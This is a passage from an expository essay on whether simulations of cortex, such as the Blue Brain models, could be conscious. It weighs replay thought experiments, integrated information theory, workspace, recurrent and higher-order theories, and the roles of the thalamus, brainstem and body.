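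Suppose she stops seeing green at the first step. Then experience would require neurons to cause one another's activity, not just to fire in the right pattern. That would rule out consciousness in a simulation where a file dictates every cell's voltage, but not in an ordinary Blue Brain run, where recorded spikes arrive only through the thalamic fibres and the cortical neurons still respond to one another. Nolte and colleagues came closer to a full replay when they replaced the spikes each neuron received from its neighbours with a recording. The simulation still computed each cell's response, but no cell affected another.

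If she loses experience only at the second step, something in the chemistry of working synapses must matter even when it doesn't affect the firing. A functionalist could hardly give this answer, because the electrodes had already stopped the neurons from influencing one another. The answer fits better with biological naturalism, and if it is right, a digital simulation would lack the relevant chemistry.

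If consciousness is lost only at the third step, the physical arrangement of the brain matters, as it does in electromagnetic field theories. A simulated cortex never has that arrangement. Two neighbouring neurons may be simulated on processors at opposite ends of a machine room, and the computer's electric field is nothing like that of a cortex.

If she sees green throughout, the pattern of activity is enough for the experience, whatever causes it. Anyone who also thinks the material is irrelevant should then accept that reading stored voltages from a disk is as good as calculating them, and that the simulation's equations would contribute nothing. Defenders of conscious simulations are therefore better off saying that she stops seeing green at the first step. This answer also fits Chalmers's definition of organisation, which includes how each part would have responded to other inputs.

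Gidon and colleagues note that replaying the activity of a stomach's cells would still digest food, and replaying the activity of a heart's cells would still pump blood. Anyone who thinks that replaying a brain's activity would not produce consciousness has to explain why consciousness is different.

In a later paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) found a second problem by running the replay on a computer. They simulated a network of five neurons with two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue switched on one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green, then added a simulated device that compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only to correct a difference.

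When they showed the network green again with the device on, the device had nothing to correct, so no current flowed and the neurons affected one another exactly as they had without it. But red light would now have produced the response to green, so the network no longer distinguished colours and its computation had changed. If experience depends on computation, switching on the device can therefore alter an experience even when the device does nothing.

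A functionalist can reply that the device is a real part of the system because it is ready to intervene. This is consistent, but it makes what a person feels now depend on what would have happened if a light had been turned on. Integrated information theory has the same consequence, although Gidon and colleagues think this is less of a problem for that theory.

They also consider replaying a recording only at the inputs, which they compare to wearing glasses that turn everything green. The subject receives only green, but the cortex could still respond to other colours. The Blue Brain team's recorded thalamic spikes likewise limit what reaches the simulated cortex without changing how it would respond to other input. Recorded input is therefore no reason to reject either of the first two premises.

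### What a simulation could teach

Yadin Dudai and Kathinka Evers, both members of the Human Brain Project, discuss what simulation means in science, what to expect from simulating a brain, and the problems peculiar to brains in *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014). Dudai is a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute, and Evers led the project's philosophical research. According to The Ethics Blog of Evers's research centre, they ask whether being able to simulate a brain function means that one understands it. Uppsala University's *Brain simulation raises questions* adds that a realistic simulation can't ignore the body, with which the brain constantly interacts.

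The project's own researchers left open whether organisation alone is enough for consciousness. According to Medical Xpress (2014), they said that a computer might be conscious if it is, but never could be if consciousness results from the organisation or functions of biological matter.

Simulations can provide evidence about the second premise. Modellers could add nitric oxide, or let the electric field act on the neurons, and see whether the simulated cortex behaves differently. If it did not, a functionalist would have no reason to require either feature.

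The first premise is much harder to test this way. A perfect simulation of a whole person would talk about colours and pains just as the person does, whether or not it felt anything, because speech depends on the organisation that the simulation copies. Chalmers accepts something similar about his switch, since he knows before anyone builds it that he would report no change. He thinks the report would still be strong evidence for his view, but Block and Searle would expect the same report.

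## Integrated information theory on living and simulated cortex

Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a living cortex could be conscious without a brainstem or body, but that the same cortex simulated on an ordinary computer could not. Giulio Tononi, who worked with Hill on the model of sleep and wakefulness, proposed the theory in 2004. Its supporters can accept two premises of the argument for a conscious simulation, that consciousness depends only on how a system's parts affect one another and that a cortex is enough for it. They reject the premise that the parts of a simulation affect one another as the parts of a cortex do, because they consider the simulation's parts to be the computer's circuits.

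### What phi measures

Integrated information theory starts from experience. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five properties that they think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite borders and it has a structure. They then ask what a physical system would need in order to have the same properties. Their central claim is that an experience is identical to a system's cause-effect structure, meaning all the ways its parts, alone and together, constrain what the system was doing a moment ago and what it will do next.

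Integrated information, written φ ("phi"), measures how much of this constraint would be lost if someone cut the system into parts. Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and at every step each copies the other's last state. If A is now on and B is off, then A must have been off and B on one step ago, and the same will be true one step from now.

The theory treats all states as equally likely beforehand, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory*, a critical assessment. The pair has four possible states, so its present state picks out one of four past states and one of four future states, which gives two bits of information about the past and two about the future.

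If the connections are cut and each unit receives random signals instead, A's present state gives no information about A's own past or future, because both depended on B. The same is true of B. Each part specifies 0 bits, whereas the whole specified 2, so all 2 bits are integrated in each direction of time.

If each unit copied its own last state instead, the pair would still specify 2 bits. But A alone would specify one of them and B alone the other, so the pair would add 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits to what its parts specify. According to the theory, these units are two separate things.

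The actual formula uses a different measure of information, tries every way of dividing the system and keeps the division that loses the least information. A cut can also remove influence in only one direction. If A influenced B but B never influenced A, cutting the path from B to A would lose nothing and phi would be zero. For the same reason, phi is zero in any network where signals only travel forward, as *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) points out.

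Many overlapping sets of units in a brain may have some integrated information (φ), but the theory counts only the set with the most, which Tononi calls a complex. In one published example, a network of six units has a φ of 0.15, but four of them have 0.27 by themselves, so those four form a complex and the whole network does not. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the contributions of all the combinations of parts inside a complex and is meant to measure how much consciousness it has.

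This rule would determine where one subject ends and another begins, which the anatomy of columns could not do. A column inside a rat's cortex has no experience of its own if it belongs to a larger complex. If a surgeon removed the column and kept it alive, it might have some slight experience.

### Living cortex, active or nearly silent

Signals from outside a complex can change its state, but according to the theory, their source does not matter. The surgeons' isolated cortex could therefore be conscious, provided its neurons still influenced one another as they do in a waking brain.

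After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere shows slow waves like those of sleep. Barrett and colleagues note that IIT predicts the low perturbational complexity index of deep sleep. If the theory is right, the hemisphere has probably lost much of its integrated information because it has lost its arousal, and an experimenter might restore that information by supplying the missing arousal chemicals, without attaching a brainstem or a body.

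Under IIT, a nearly silent cortex could still be conscious if its neurons remained responsive. Phi depends on what each neuron would do in other circumstances, so a silent neuron contributes as long as it could fire. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows that even a system stuck in one state, and so "dynamically 'dead'", might have an experience of "pure presence". If a drug prevented the same neurons from firing, a recording might look the same, but the neurons could no longer affect one another and phi would collapse.

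The theory also has to explain why some brain tissue seems to contribute nothing to experience. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) ask why the cortex produces consciousness while the cerebellum, which has more neurons, does not. The theory attributes this to the cerebellum's structure, which consists of many small circuits that hardly interact. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist and the theory's best-known advocate after Tononi, cited evidence from patients in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation. He said that damage to particular parts of the cortex can remove colour, motion or faces from experience, and that people who lose the use of the whole cortex become unconscious. This is good evidence that people need a cortex to be conscious, but it does not show that a cortex is enough, because the patients who stayed conscious also had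 a working brainstem.

Tononi and his colleagues expect the main complex to lie towards the back of the human cortex, where most of the sensory areas are. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) cites studies of brain damage, electrical stimulation and recordings that point to this region, as well as unfinished work with approximate measures of phi. Another reason is that many sensory areas contain maps in which neighbouring neurons connect to one another, somewhat like a grid, and grids have high phi.

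Andrew Haun and Tononi argued in 2019 that a grid also explains why visual space feels extended. In Barrett and colleagues' summary of the argument, any connected group of units in a grid adds something to the cause-effect structure, because dividing the group always cuts a connection. A group with a gap in it adds nothing as a group. The connected groups overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in the visual field, and Haun and Tononi identify one pattern with the other.

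The touch cortex in the Blue Brain models is also a sensory area with a map, in this case of the body. Under the theory, a living piece of this cortex is a good candidate for consciousness.

### A computer that copies four logic gates

Tononi and Koch, in the published version of *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), consider a computer that simulates the biophysics of a human brain's neurons and synapses, which is the Blue Brain method applied to a person. They deny that it would be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star would not bend space-time around itself. Searle's pizza example is similar, and the star analogy alone is no more decisive. But IIT supports the analogy with a calculation. Phi is a property of physical units, so it has to be calculated from the chips, not from the voltages and synapses they represent.

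*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with Tononi and Koch among its co-authors, describes a case small enough to analyse, in which a basic computer simulates a system of four logic gates. The four gates, called P, Q, R and S, are each on or off, so the system has 16 possible states, and the wiring determines which state follows which. The computer has 117 gates and keeps its program in memory, as ordinary computers do, so a different program would make it simulate a different system. With the right program, it reproduces everything the four gates do.

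*Only what exists can cause* reports that the four original gates form a single complex with phi above zero. The computer as a whole has 29 times as many gates, but its phi is exactly zero because it can be divided without losing anything. Some of its parts, including the memory registers and the clock that keeps the circuits in step, have a little integrated information. But their cause-effect structures are trivial and stay the same whatever the computer simulates.

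An obvious objection is that this analysis of the computer is at the wrong scale. A brain examined molecule by molecule does not look like a network of neurons either. Perhaps one should group the 117 gates into four clusters that stand for P, Q, R and S, and calculate phi for those clusters.

The theory allows grouping and selects the scale at which phi is highest. However, Marshall and colleagues require each group to have irreducible cause-effect power itself, so an integrated whole cannot be built from parts that are not integrated. A neuron may well meet this requirement. It is much harder to find four such groups in the computer, where the memory holding P's value affects the memory holding Q's only through shared circuits that read one and write the other. Much of the disagreement about computers is about this requirement. Someone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that a part may be any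 pattern that plays the right role has little reason to accept it.

### Supercomputers and neuromorphic chips

*Only what exists can cause* claims that the result holds for systems of any size, so it would apply to a computer as large as Fugaku, which ran the whole-mouse-cortex model. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch expect a digital computer to have very low phi because each transistor depends on only a few others, whereas a cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses. If they are right, Fugaku contains a vast number of tiny complexes, which Tononi and his colleagues call "dust", and it would contain the same kind of dust whether it was simulating a cortex or forecasting the weather.

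Making the simulation more biologically accurate would not answer the theory's objection, because this would change only the program, and the objection is to the machine running it. The objection therefore applies as much to the idealised cortical simulation as to the 2015 column.

When Koch was chief scientist and president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, the computing magazine Communications of the ACM asked him whether a supercomputer that simulated the brain in all its biological detail would be conscious. He said no, because whether such a machine simulates the weather, plays poker or simulates a human brain, "its integrated information is minute". The Allen Institute later helped to build the whole-mouse-cortex model, which by Koch's reasoning would feel almost nothing. In an earlier interview, Scientific American's *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity*, he had argued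 that only a theory based on information could deal with newborn babies, bees and iPhones alike.

But nobody has calculated phi for Fugaku or any other real computer. Findlay and colleagues analysed one small design, and extending their result to thousands of processors that exchange messages requires a further argument. Marshall and colleagues are more careful than Koch. They write that no computer is conscious because of the functions it performs, but that it "remains to be studied" whether one could be conscious because of its own physical cause-effect power.

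The answer may be different for neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits physically imitate neurons. If every neuron in a cortex had its own circuit, and wires joined the circuits as axons and synapses join the neurons, the machine would physically have the cortex's organisation. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people are. Koch told the magazine that neuromorphic or quantum computers could in principle have much more integrated information than ordinary computers.

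Under IIT, a machine labelled neuromorphic could still be closer to an ordinary computer if some of its circuits each simulated several neurons in turn, or sent all their spikes through a shared channel. *Only what exists can cause* does not cover fully neuromorphic or quantum machines. IIT still differs from Seth's view, because it does not require metabolism or living cells.

The theory also implies that consciousness would be lost at an odd point in Chalmers's thought experiments. A brain with one chip for each neuron could remain conscious if every chip counted as a proper unit. Experience would disappear later, as fewer and fewer clerks took over the work of all the neurons, even though the system's behavior stayed the same.

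### Conscious grids

The best-known objection to IIT is that it implies too much consciousness in very simple devices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. One of his examples was a circuit for Reed–Solomon decoding, a standard way of correcting errors in data. A large enough version would have a higher phi than a human brain, and the theory would imply that it was far more conscious than any person.

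Tononi wrote a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. In the reply's title, Tononi advised Aaronson to "stare at a blank wall and reconsider". He accepted that a large grid of simple units would be conscious, and did not try to change the theory so that grids would score zero. He thought the grid's experience might be something like seeing empty space.

Barrett and colleagues try to make this easier to accept. An inactive grid never changes state, so its experience would never change either. It would consist only of blank space, with no sense of time passing. They suggest describing consciousness by other quantities as well as Φ, such as how much its contents vary and how complex they are. A huge inactive grid would have a high Φ but score close to zero on the other quantities.

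That makes the result less absurd, but the grid still has an experience. Supporters of the theory cannot easily reject this, because they use the same property of grids to explain visual space, and it is one reason they favour the back of the cortex as the seat of consciousness. They are therefore committed to saying that an idle sheet of identical logic gates feels something, while a working simulation of nine million neurons adds nothing to whatever experience the tiny, separate parts of its computer already have.

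### A quantity without a value for brains

Barrett and colleagues think the theory's mathematics is a more serious problem than the grids. Phi has never been calculated for a real physical system, and they argue that it isn't defined for brains. The formula requires the probability of each next state given the present state alone. But if a brain's state is described by which neurons are firing now, its next state also depends on what they did earlier, for instance because a neuron that has just fired needs time to recover. A fuller description might solve this, but the theory requires comparing all possible descriptions to find the one with the highest phi, and the comparison has no answer if phi is undefined for even one of them. Quantities that vary continuously, such as a neuron's voltage, cause another problem, because their values can't all be treated as equally likely unless they have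 firm limits.

Modellers can save and restart the complete state of a detailed simulation, so they could try to use one to estimate the phi of a living column. This would be difficult because, even if each of the column's 31,000 neurons were simply on or off, the column would have 2³¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which Barrett and colleagues insist is a proxy for phi, not an approximation to it. An approximation has a limit on how wrong it can be, whereas a proxy gives only some idea of the quantity, as a country's economic output does of its living standards. The index reflects at most two of the theory's starting properties, and other theories can also explain its success. The evidence that phi peaks at the back of the cortex and Koch's confident remark that one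 can compute how little causal power ordinary chips have share the same weakness.

The comparison of the four gates with the 117-gate computer still holds, because the formula applies to systems that simple. Haun and Tononi's account of space is also unaffected, because it doesn't need an exact value. Barrett and colleagues are undecided whether anyone can repair the general formula. One repair they discuss would base the theory on continuous fields, especially the brain's electromagnetic field. A neuromorphic copy of a cortex might then not be conscious after all, because its field could differ even if its wiring matched.

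### Experience without a difference in behaviour

A third complaint is that IIT makes consciousness irrelevant to what a system does. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes two small networks that respond in the same way to every sequence of inputs over four time steps. According to the theory, the network with feedback loops is conscious, while the one that passes signals only forward, using extra units to carry earlier states along, is not conscious.

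Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into what they called the unfolding argument. Any network with loops has a forward-only equivalent that would produce the same button presses and reports. Experiments on consciousness rely on such reports, so no experiment could show that the loops matter for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories like IIT are either false or impossible to test.

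Supporters reply that reports are only a means of studying people, whose consciousness nobody doubts. *What we are is more than what we do* describes consciousness as a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so the behaviour of two systems does not settle whether both are conscious. Marshall and colleagues propose to test the theory on healthy adults first and extend it to machines only as far as those tests justify. This order is reasonable, but extending the theory to machines requires assuming that consciousness in people depends on cause-effect structure, and not on some function that always accompanies it in a brain. A functionalist would explain the same evidence by the function, and would expect a simulation that performed it to be conscious.

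The human tests have given mixed results so far. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment designed jointly by supporters of IIT and of its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory. Workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the cortex playing a leading part. The team showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity. As IIT predicted, areas at the back of the cortex carried information about an image for as long as it was visible. IIT also predicted that these areas would stay synchronised with one another, but they did not. Workspace theory did no better, because the burst of frontal activity that its supporters expected when an image disappeared was mostly absent.

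## Workspace, recurrent-processing and higher-order theories

Global workspace theory ties consciousness to what a brain does with information, as do recurrent processing theory and higher-order theories on most readings. If processing by simulated neurons can count, a simulation could in principle meet these theories' requirements as well as living tissue can. But the simulated cortex would have to carry out the processing each theory describes, and nobody has shown that any existing detailed model does.

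### Competition, ignition and broadcast

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the mind as a set of specialised modules, such as those for sight, memory and movement, that work unconsciously and in parallel. The modules share information through a workspace that can hold only a little at a time, and whatever is in the workspace is conscious.

The modules' contents compete for limited space in the workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) gives the example of people who see a different image with each eye, and whose experience alternates between the two. The strength of each signal and the person's attention both affect which image wins. The workspace then broadcasts the winner back to many modules at once, so someone who consciously sees a cup can reach for it, name it and remember it later.

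The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory. In their account, information enters the workspace through ignition, in which a group of neurons across many areas suddenly starts firing together, keeps firing for a few hundred milliseconds and inhibits competing neurons. These neurons have long axons, and *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* places them mostly in prefrontal, parieto-temporal and cingulate cortex, far from the first sensory areas.

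*The Ignition Index* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the theory's prediction as a formula. If s is the strength of a stimulus, from 0 to 1, the probability of ignition is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s − s₀)))

Here s₀ is the threshold and β determines how sharp it is. With a threshold of 0.5 and a β of 20, increasing the strength from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability from 12 to 88 per cent. With a β of 2, the same increase raises it only from 45 to 55 per cent.

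On each trial, the late response should be either strong or almost absent. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in people listening for sounds, including when they did not have to report what they heard.

### Simple models that ignite

In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated columns of 120 simplified neurons, each with its own thalamic cells. A single column fired only while its stimulus lasted. They then linked columns into four levels, from early sensory cortex upwards, with two columns at each level to represent two competing stimuli.

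A very short stimulus sent one pulse of activity up through the levels. A slightly longer one also produced a second wave, because the higher levels sent excitation back to the lower ones that had activated them. All four levels then fired together for 200 to 300 milliseconds, while the columns for the other stimulus were inhibited. When Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, the second wave was either strong or missing. After they cut the connections from higher to lower levels, it never appeared.

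Ignition also depended on arousal, which the model represents as a single current. With a strong current, a 5-millisecond stimulus could trigger ignition. With a weaker current, the stimulus had to last more than 30 milliseconds, and if the current was weaker still, there was no ignition and the response stayed in the first area.

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, modelled 40 areas of macaque cortex without a thalamus. They linked the areas according to measured connections and represented each one by the average activity of three populations of cells. They then stimulated the primary visual area for 50 milliseconds. On some trials, activity in the frontal and parietal cortex jumped to a high level after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there. On others it died away, and only random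 noise differed between the trials. The team had adjusted the model so that one prefrontal area could stay at either a high or a low level of activity, but about 17 areas could do so.

Realistic ignition required both the right wiring and the right balance between two receptors for the transmitter glutamate, the fast AMPA receptor and the slower NMDA receptor. With some balances, activity died away everywhere, and with others the entire cortex became stuck at a high level of activity. Signals travelling up from the senses had to act mainly through AMPA receptors, while signals coming back needed a larger share of NMDA receptors. The model predicted that the NMDA share would fall from sensory areas to higher ones, and measurements from 109 regions of macaque cortex confirmed this.

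A cortex-only simulation can therefore ignite, although this one needed a "vigilance" current to stand in for arousal. Klatzmann and colleagues point out that their mechanism could correctly explain this brain activity even if workspace theory is wrong about consciousness.

### Ignition in the detailed models

The closest thing to ignition in the 2015 column is the all-or-nothing waves it produces at high calcium. But these waves spread through all the tissue, whereas ignition selects one content and suppresses its competitors. The column also has no other modules to broadcast to, since a piece of primary touch cortex is at most part of one module.

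In the 2024 somatosensory model, a simulated touch that activates one area activates others up to a tenth of a second later. These areas all do much the same job for different parts of the body, and none could use the touch to plan a movement or form a memory, so this is not broadcast as global workspace theory defines it. The network-wide bursts at the highest firing rate do not select a content either. Any settings that produced ignition would have failed the team's whisker test, because it excluded long-lasting responses.

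The whole-mouse-cortex model has a better chance of showing ignition, because it includes the long-range connections between cortical areas. Its builders have not reported a test for this, but they could give a sensory area the same brief, near-threshold input 100 times and see whether the late responses fall into two groups. At the published speed, simulating 100 half-second trials would take Fugaku less than half an hour. Results from the macaque model suggest that the test could fail unless the balance of receptors is right, with activity either dying out or taking over the whole cortex.

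The idealised cortical simulation would ignite whenever the real cortex would, if arousal were supplied from outside. It would lack the modules below the cortex, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require broadcast only to "sufficiently many" modules, and a whole cortex contains many. It is therefore a candidate for consciousness under workspace theory.

So far, the models known to ignite have very little biological detail, and nobody has shown ignition in the most detailed ones. More detailed models could help show where in a neuron ignition happens. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* quotes Dehaene and Changeux's view that it appears in the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. But the macaque model ignites without dendrites or layers, so they do not seem necessary for ignition.

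Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that consciousness requires ignition, since a system could choose between competing contents in some other way and act just as coherently. They would still require parallel modules, competition for entry to a workspace, a workspace that maintains and manipulates its contents, and broadcast. The Blue Brain models have no workspace, so they do not meet even these weaker requirements.

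### Feedback that organises a percept

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first sweep of signals from the senses up through the cortex is unconscious, and that experience begins when higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones. The frontal cortex need not take part, so under this theory its absence from a simulation would not rule out consciousness.

Having feedback connections is a very weak condition for consciousness. The 2015 column contains loops between its layers, and Nolte and colleagues found that its internal connections amplify the response to a touch. If any loop were enough, the column would qualify, but so would living cortex in deep sleep. A more plausible condition is that feedback must organise a percept, for example by making cells respond differently to an edge depending on whether it belongs to an object or the background.

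*A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* describes a simulation of macaque visual cortex which, according to *Building on models*, covers all the vision-related areas in one hemisphere. At rest, activity in the simulation travelled mainly from higher areas to lower ones, as it does in experiments on visual imagery and sleep. Imagery is conscious and deep sleep mostly is not, so we can't tell from the direction of activity whether there is experience. Because the model was at rest, it also had no image to organise.

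In the 2024 somatosensory model, signals from a simulated touch travel along a feedback pathway, but nobody has tested whether the returning signals change how the model represents the touch, for instance by combining two neighbouring touches into a single object. The Allen Institute's visual model fails the stronger condition because its feedback was a recording.

Modellers could test the whole-mouse-cortex model more fairly by presenting a shape against a patterned background, checking whether cells in the first visual area respond more strongly to the shape than to the background, and then cutting the feedback to see whether the difference disappears. The idealised simulation would pass this test if the living cortex does.

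### Representing one's own states

According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, seeing red is conscious when it comes with a thought, usually unnoticed, that one is seeing red. Other versions require only that the brain judge whether its sensory activity is a reliable signal or noise.

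Nothing in the published results suggests that the detailed models do either. Some neurons in the 2015 column respond very reliably, but the researchers found this by comparing runs, and no part of the column keeps track of its own reliability. Klatzmann and colleagues trained a program to tell from the activity of other areas whether the prefrontal area would ignite. That activity contained the information, but the simulated cortex did not use it to represent its own state, and they say that their model does not address self-awareness or metacognition (knowledge of one's own mental states).

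According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, a brain needs a simplified model of its own attention to control it, much as it needs a model of where its limbs are. On this theory, people believe they have an inner awareness because the model describes their attention that way. The competition between stimuli in Dehaene and Changeux's network is a rudimentary form of attention, but the network lacks the model of attention that the theory requires. In the Blue Brain simulations, the experimenters decide which inputs and cells to activate.

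Under higher-order theories, whether the idealised simulation would be conscious depends on the species it copies. If rats cannot represent their own mental states, a perfect copy of a rat's cortex can't either, so neither would be conscious under these theories. A copy of a human cortex would be much more likely to qualify.

Theories of predictive processing treat perception as a choice between hypotheses about what is causing the sensory signals. *Perception and self-organized instability* links this choice to ignition. On this view, a simulated cortex would need to predict its input and correct the predictions when they are wrong. In Klatzmann and colleagues' model, higher areas tend to suppress lower ones once a stimulus has triggered ignition, as they might if they were cancelling input they had already explained. But this suppression is evidence of prediction only if it changes with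 what the higher areas predict. The Blue Brain team has not shown that its 2024 model predicts its input.

### Wiring without a history

It is also doubtful that the activity in these models represents anything. The Blue Brain team's algorithm placed synapses by general rules rather than copying them from a particular rat that had learned from experience. Some philosophers hold that a brain state represents something only if evolution or learning gave it that role. If they are right, the 2015 column may respond to a simulated touch without representing one, and a workspace in such a model would have no content to broadcast.

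It is hard to say whether the simulated touch cells that responded to striped patterns represented stripes, pressure on the skin or nothing. In a rat, the connection to the skin and years of evolution help determine what such cells represent. The simulation has only the anatomy it borrows from touch cortex and the modellers' description of what the input fibres carry.

One reply is that newborn babies have learned very little about the world, yet few people would deny that they can feel. This shows that experience does not require much learning, but a newborn's brain already has a history of activity. Dehaene and Changeux cite evidence that spontaneous movements and waves of activity in the retina help shape an embryo's neural connections. The Blue Brain models reflect some of the results of development because their data come from the brains of young rats, but averaging those data leaves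 out whatever an individual rat has learned.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give another reply, this one to the claim that a workspace must have been trained. They imagine a machine that instantly assembles an exact duplicate of a person out of lifeless parts. They think the duplicate would be conscious even though its brain has never learned anything. They add that a condition that excludes biological brains would also exclude "a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a human brain", so it would be odd to require training only of artificial systems.

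This reply is stronger for an idealised simulation of one particular brain, which, like the duplicate, would have all the connections that the original person acquired by learning. It is weaker for the 2015 column and the 2024 model, which have no such connections. A defender of historical theories can also reject the intuition. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a similar duplicate of himself and concluded that it would have no thoughts, because its words and states had no history connecting them to the world.

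Modellers could avoid the dispute by letting a simulation learn. The Blue Brain team has already studied how synapses change in the 2024 model. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* describes a much simpler network of spiking neurons that learned trace conditioning, in which an animal associates two events separated by a gap. After training, the network responded with stable activity in particular columns, which the paper interprets as ignition. This activity is more plausibly about the events than an untrained column's firing is, even though the network's neurons are less realistic.

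### Counting indicators

In a 2023 report on consciousness in artificial systems, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assumed computational functionalism and drew a single list of indicators from several theories. A system with more indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness, but no particular number of indicators makes it conscious. The first four rows below give the indicators for workspace theory, as quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The other rows summarise what recurrent-processing and higher-order theories would add.

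| Indicator | 2015 column | 2024 somatosensory model | Whole-mouse-cortex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules working in parallel | No | Barely, since its areas do similar jobs | Many areas, functions untested |
| Limited workspace that selects its contents | No | No | Untested |
| Broadcast to all modules | No | No | Untested |
| Attention that the workspace can direct from module to module | No | No | Untested |
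| Recurrent connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback that organises percepts | Not shown | Not shown | Untested |
| Representation of its own states | Not shown | Not shown | Untested |

Recurrence is the only indicator that all three models clearly have, and it is the easiest to satisfy. The indicator method is useful because it distinguishes the indicators a model lacks from those nobody has tested for. But it does not provide a way to weigh the indicators, or to assess the models if its basic assumption is false.

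In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) address both problems by combining indicators with the probability one assigns to each kind of theory. The theories range from those concerned only with behaviour to those that require an organism in its environment. Applied to language models, the method gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn that these are not empirical estimates. A cortical simulation would probably produce a wide range too, since the theories disagree about whether its lack of a body matters.

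### The problem of tiny workspaces

The workspace indicators may be too easy to satisfy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a network of five neurons that almost meets their conditions. Two neurons sense different inputs, two act as the workspace, and one moves a robotic limb. One workspace neuron controls what enters, and the other processes it and sends the result to the limb and back to the sensors. With a few more neurons, the network might meet all the conditions, but hardly anyone would believe it was conscious.

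Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that supporters of such theories must either accept very simple conscious systems or explain what these systems lack. Requiring a minimum number of neurons would be arbitrary if the only purpose were to avoid an embarrassing result. She cites Lamme as willing to accept minimal consciousness. Supporters of workspace theory are generally unwilling to do so. Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that their simple model did not fully describe a conscious workspace.

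Albantakis helped develop integrated information theory, which accepts that some very simple systems are conscious, so she is not neutral in this dispute. Her criticism is still fair. Workspace theory does not define exactly what counts as broadcast, or specify which of two overlapping workspaces would be the subject. *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* similarly objects that the theory gives no measure of how widespread processing must be. The paper points out that people can drive a short distance without reporting any experience of it, even though driving seems to involve a lot of the brain.

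Dehaene and Changeux's network of simplified neurons comes closer to a workspace than the Blue Brain model with its 4.2 million detailed neurons. Anyone who thinks the small network is obviously unconscious needs a requirement for consciousness beyond a workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to adding one, and they consider several, including the ability to think, to act as an agent, or to have a point of view. Having a point of view may involve telling changes caused by one's own movements from changes in the outside world. These requirements would exclude the five-neuron network, but agency and a point of view would also be hard for a cortex-only simulation to achieve, because it cannot move.

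## Theories that require a thalamus, a brainstem or a body

Workspace theory gives the thalamus a minor role, and recurrent-processing and higher-order theories are almost entirely about the cortex. Other theories treat the thalamus, the brainstem or the body as essential. If one of these is right, a simulation of the cortex alone could be perfect and still not be a candidate for consciousness.

### Constituents, enabling conditions and sources of content

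A part of the body can matter to consciousness as a constituent, an enabling condition or a source of content. What a constituent does is part of having the experience. An enabling condition keeps the constituents working, as the heart does by supplying the brain with blood. A pump takes over this job during heart surgery, and nobody supposes that it becomes part of the patient's mind. A source of content, such as the eyes, affects what someone experiences, but people who lose their sight remain conscious.

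These roles determine what could replace a missing part. If the brainstem only enables consciousness, anything with the same effect on the cortex can replace it, and injected noise and a few well-chosen settings might be enough. If the thalamus only supplies content, a recording can replace it, and leaving it out would make experience poorer without abolishing it. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, give the example of people in flotation tanks, who stay conscious although they sense very little.

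If the missing part is a constituent of experience, its replacement has to do whatever made the original a constituent. A current that keeps neurons close to firing imitates one effect of the brainstem on the cortex and nothing else the brainstem does. The simulation could then reproduce cortical activity exactly and still feel nothing.

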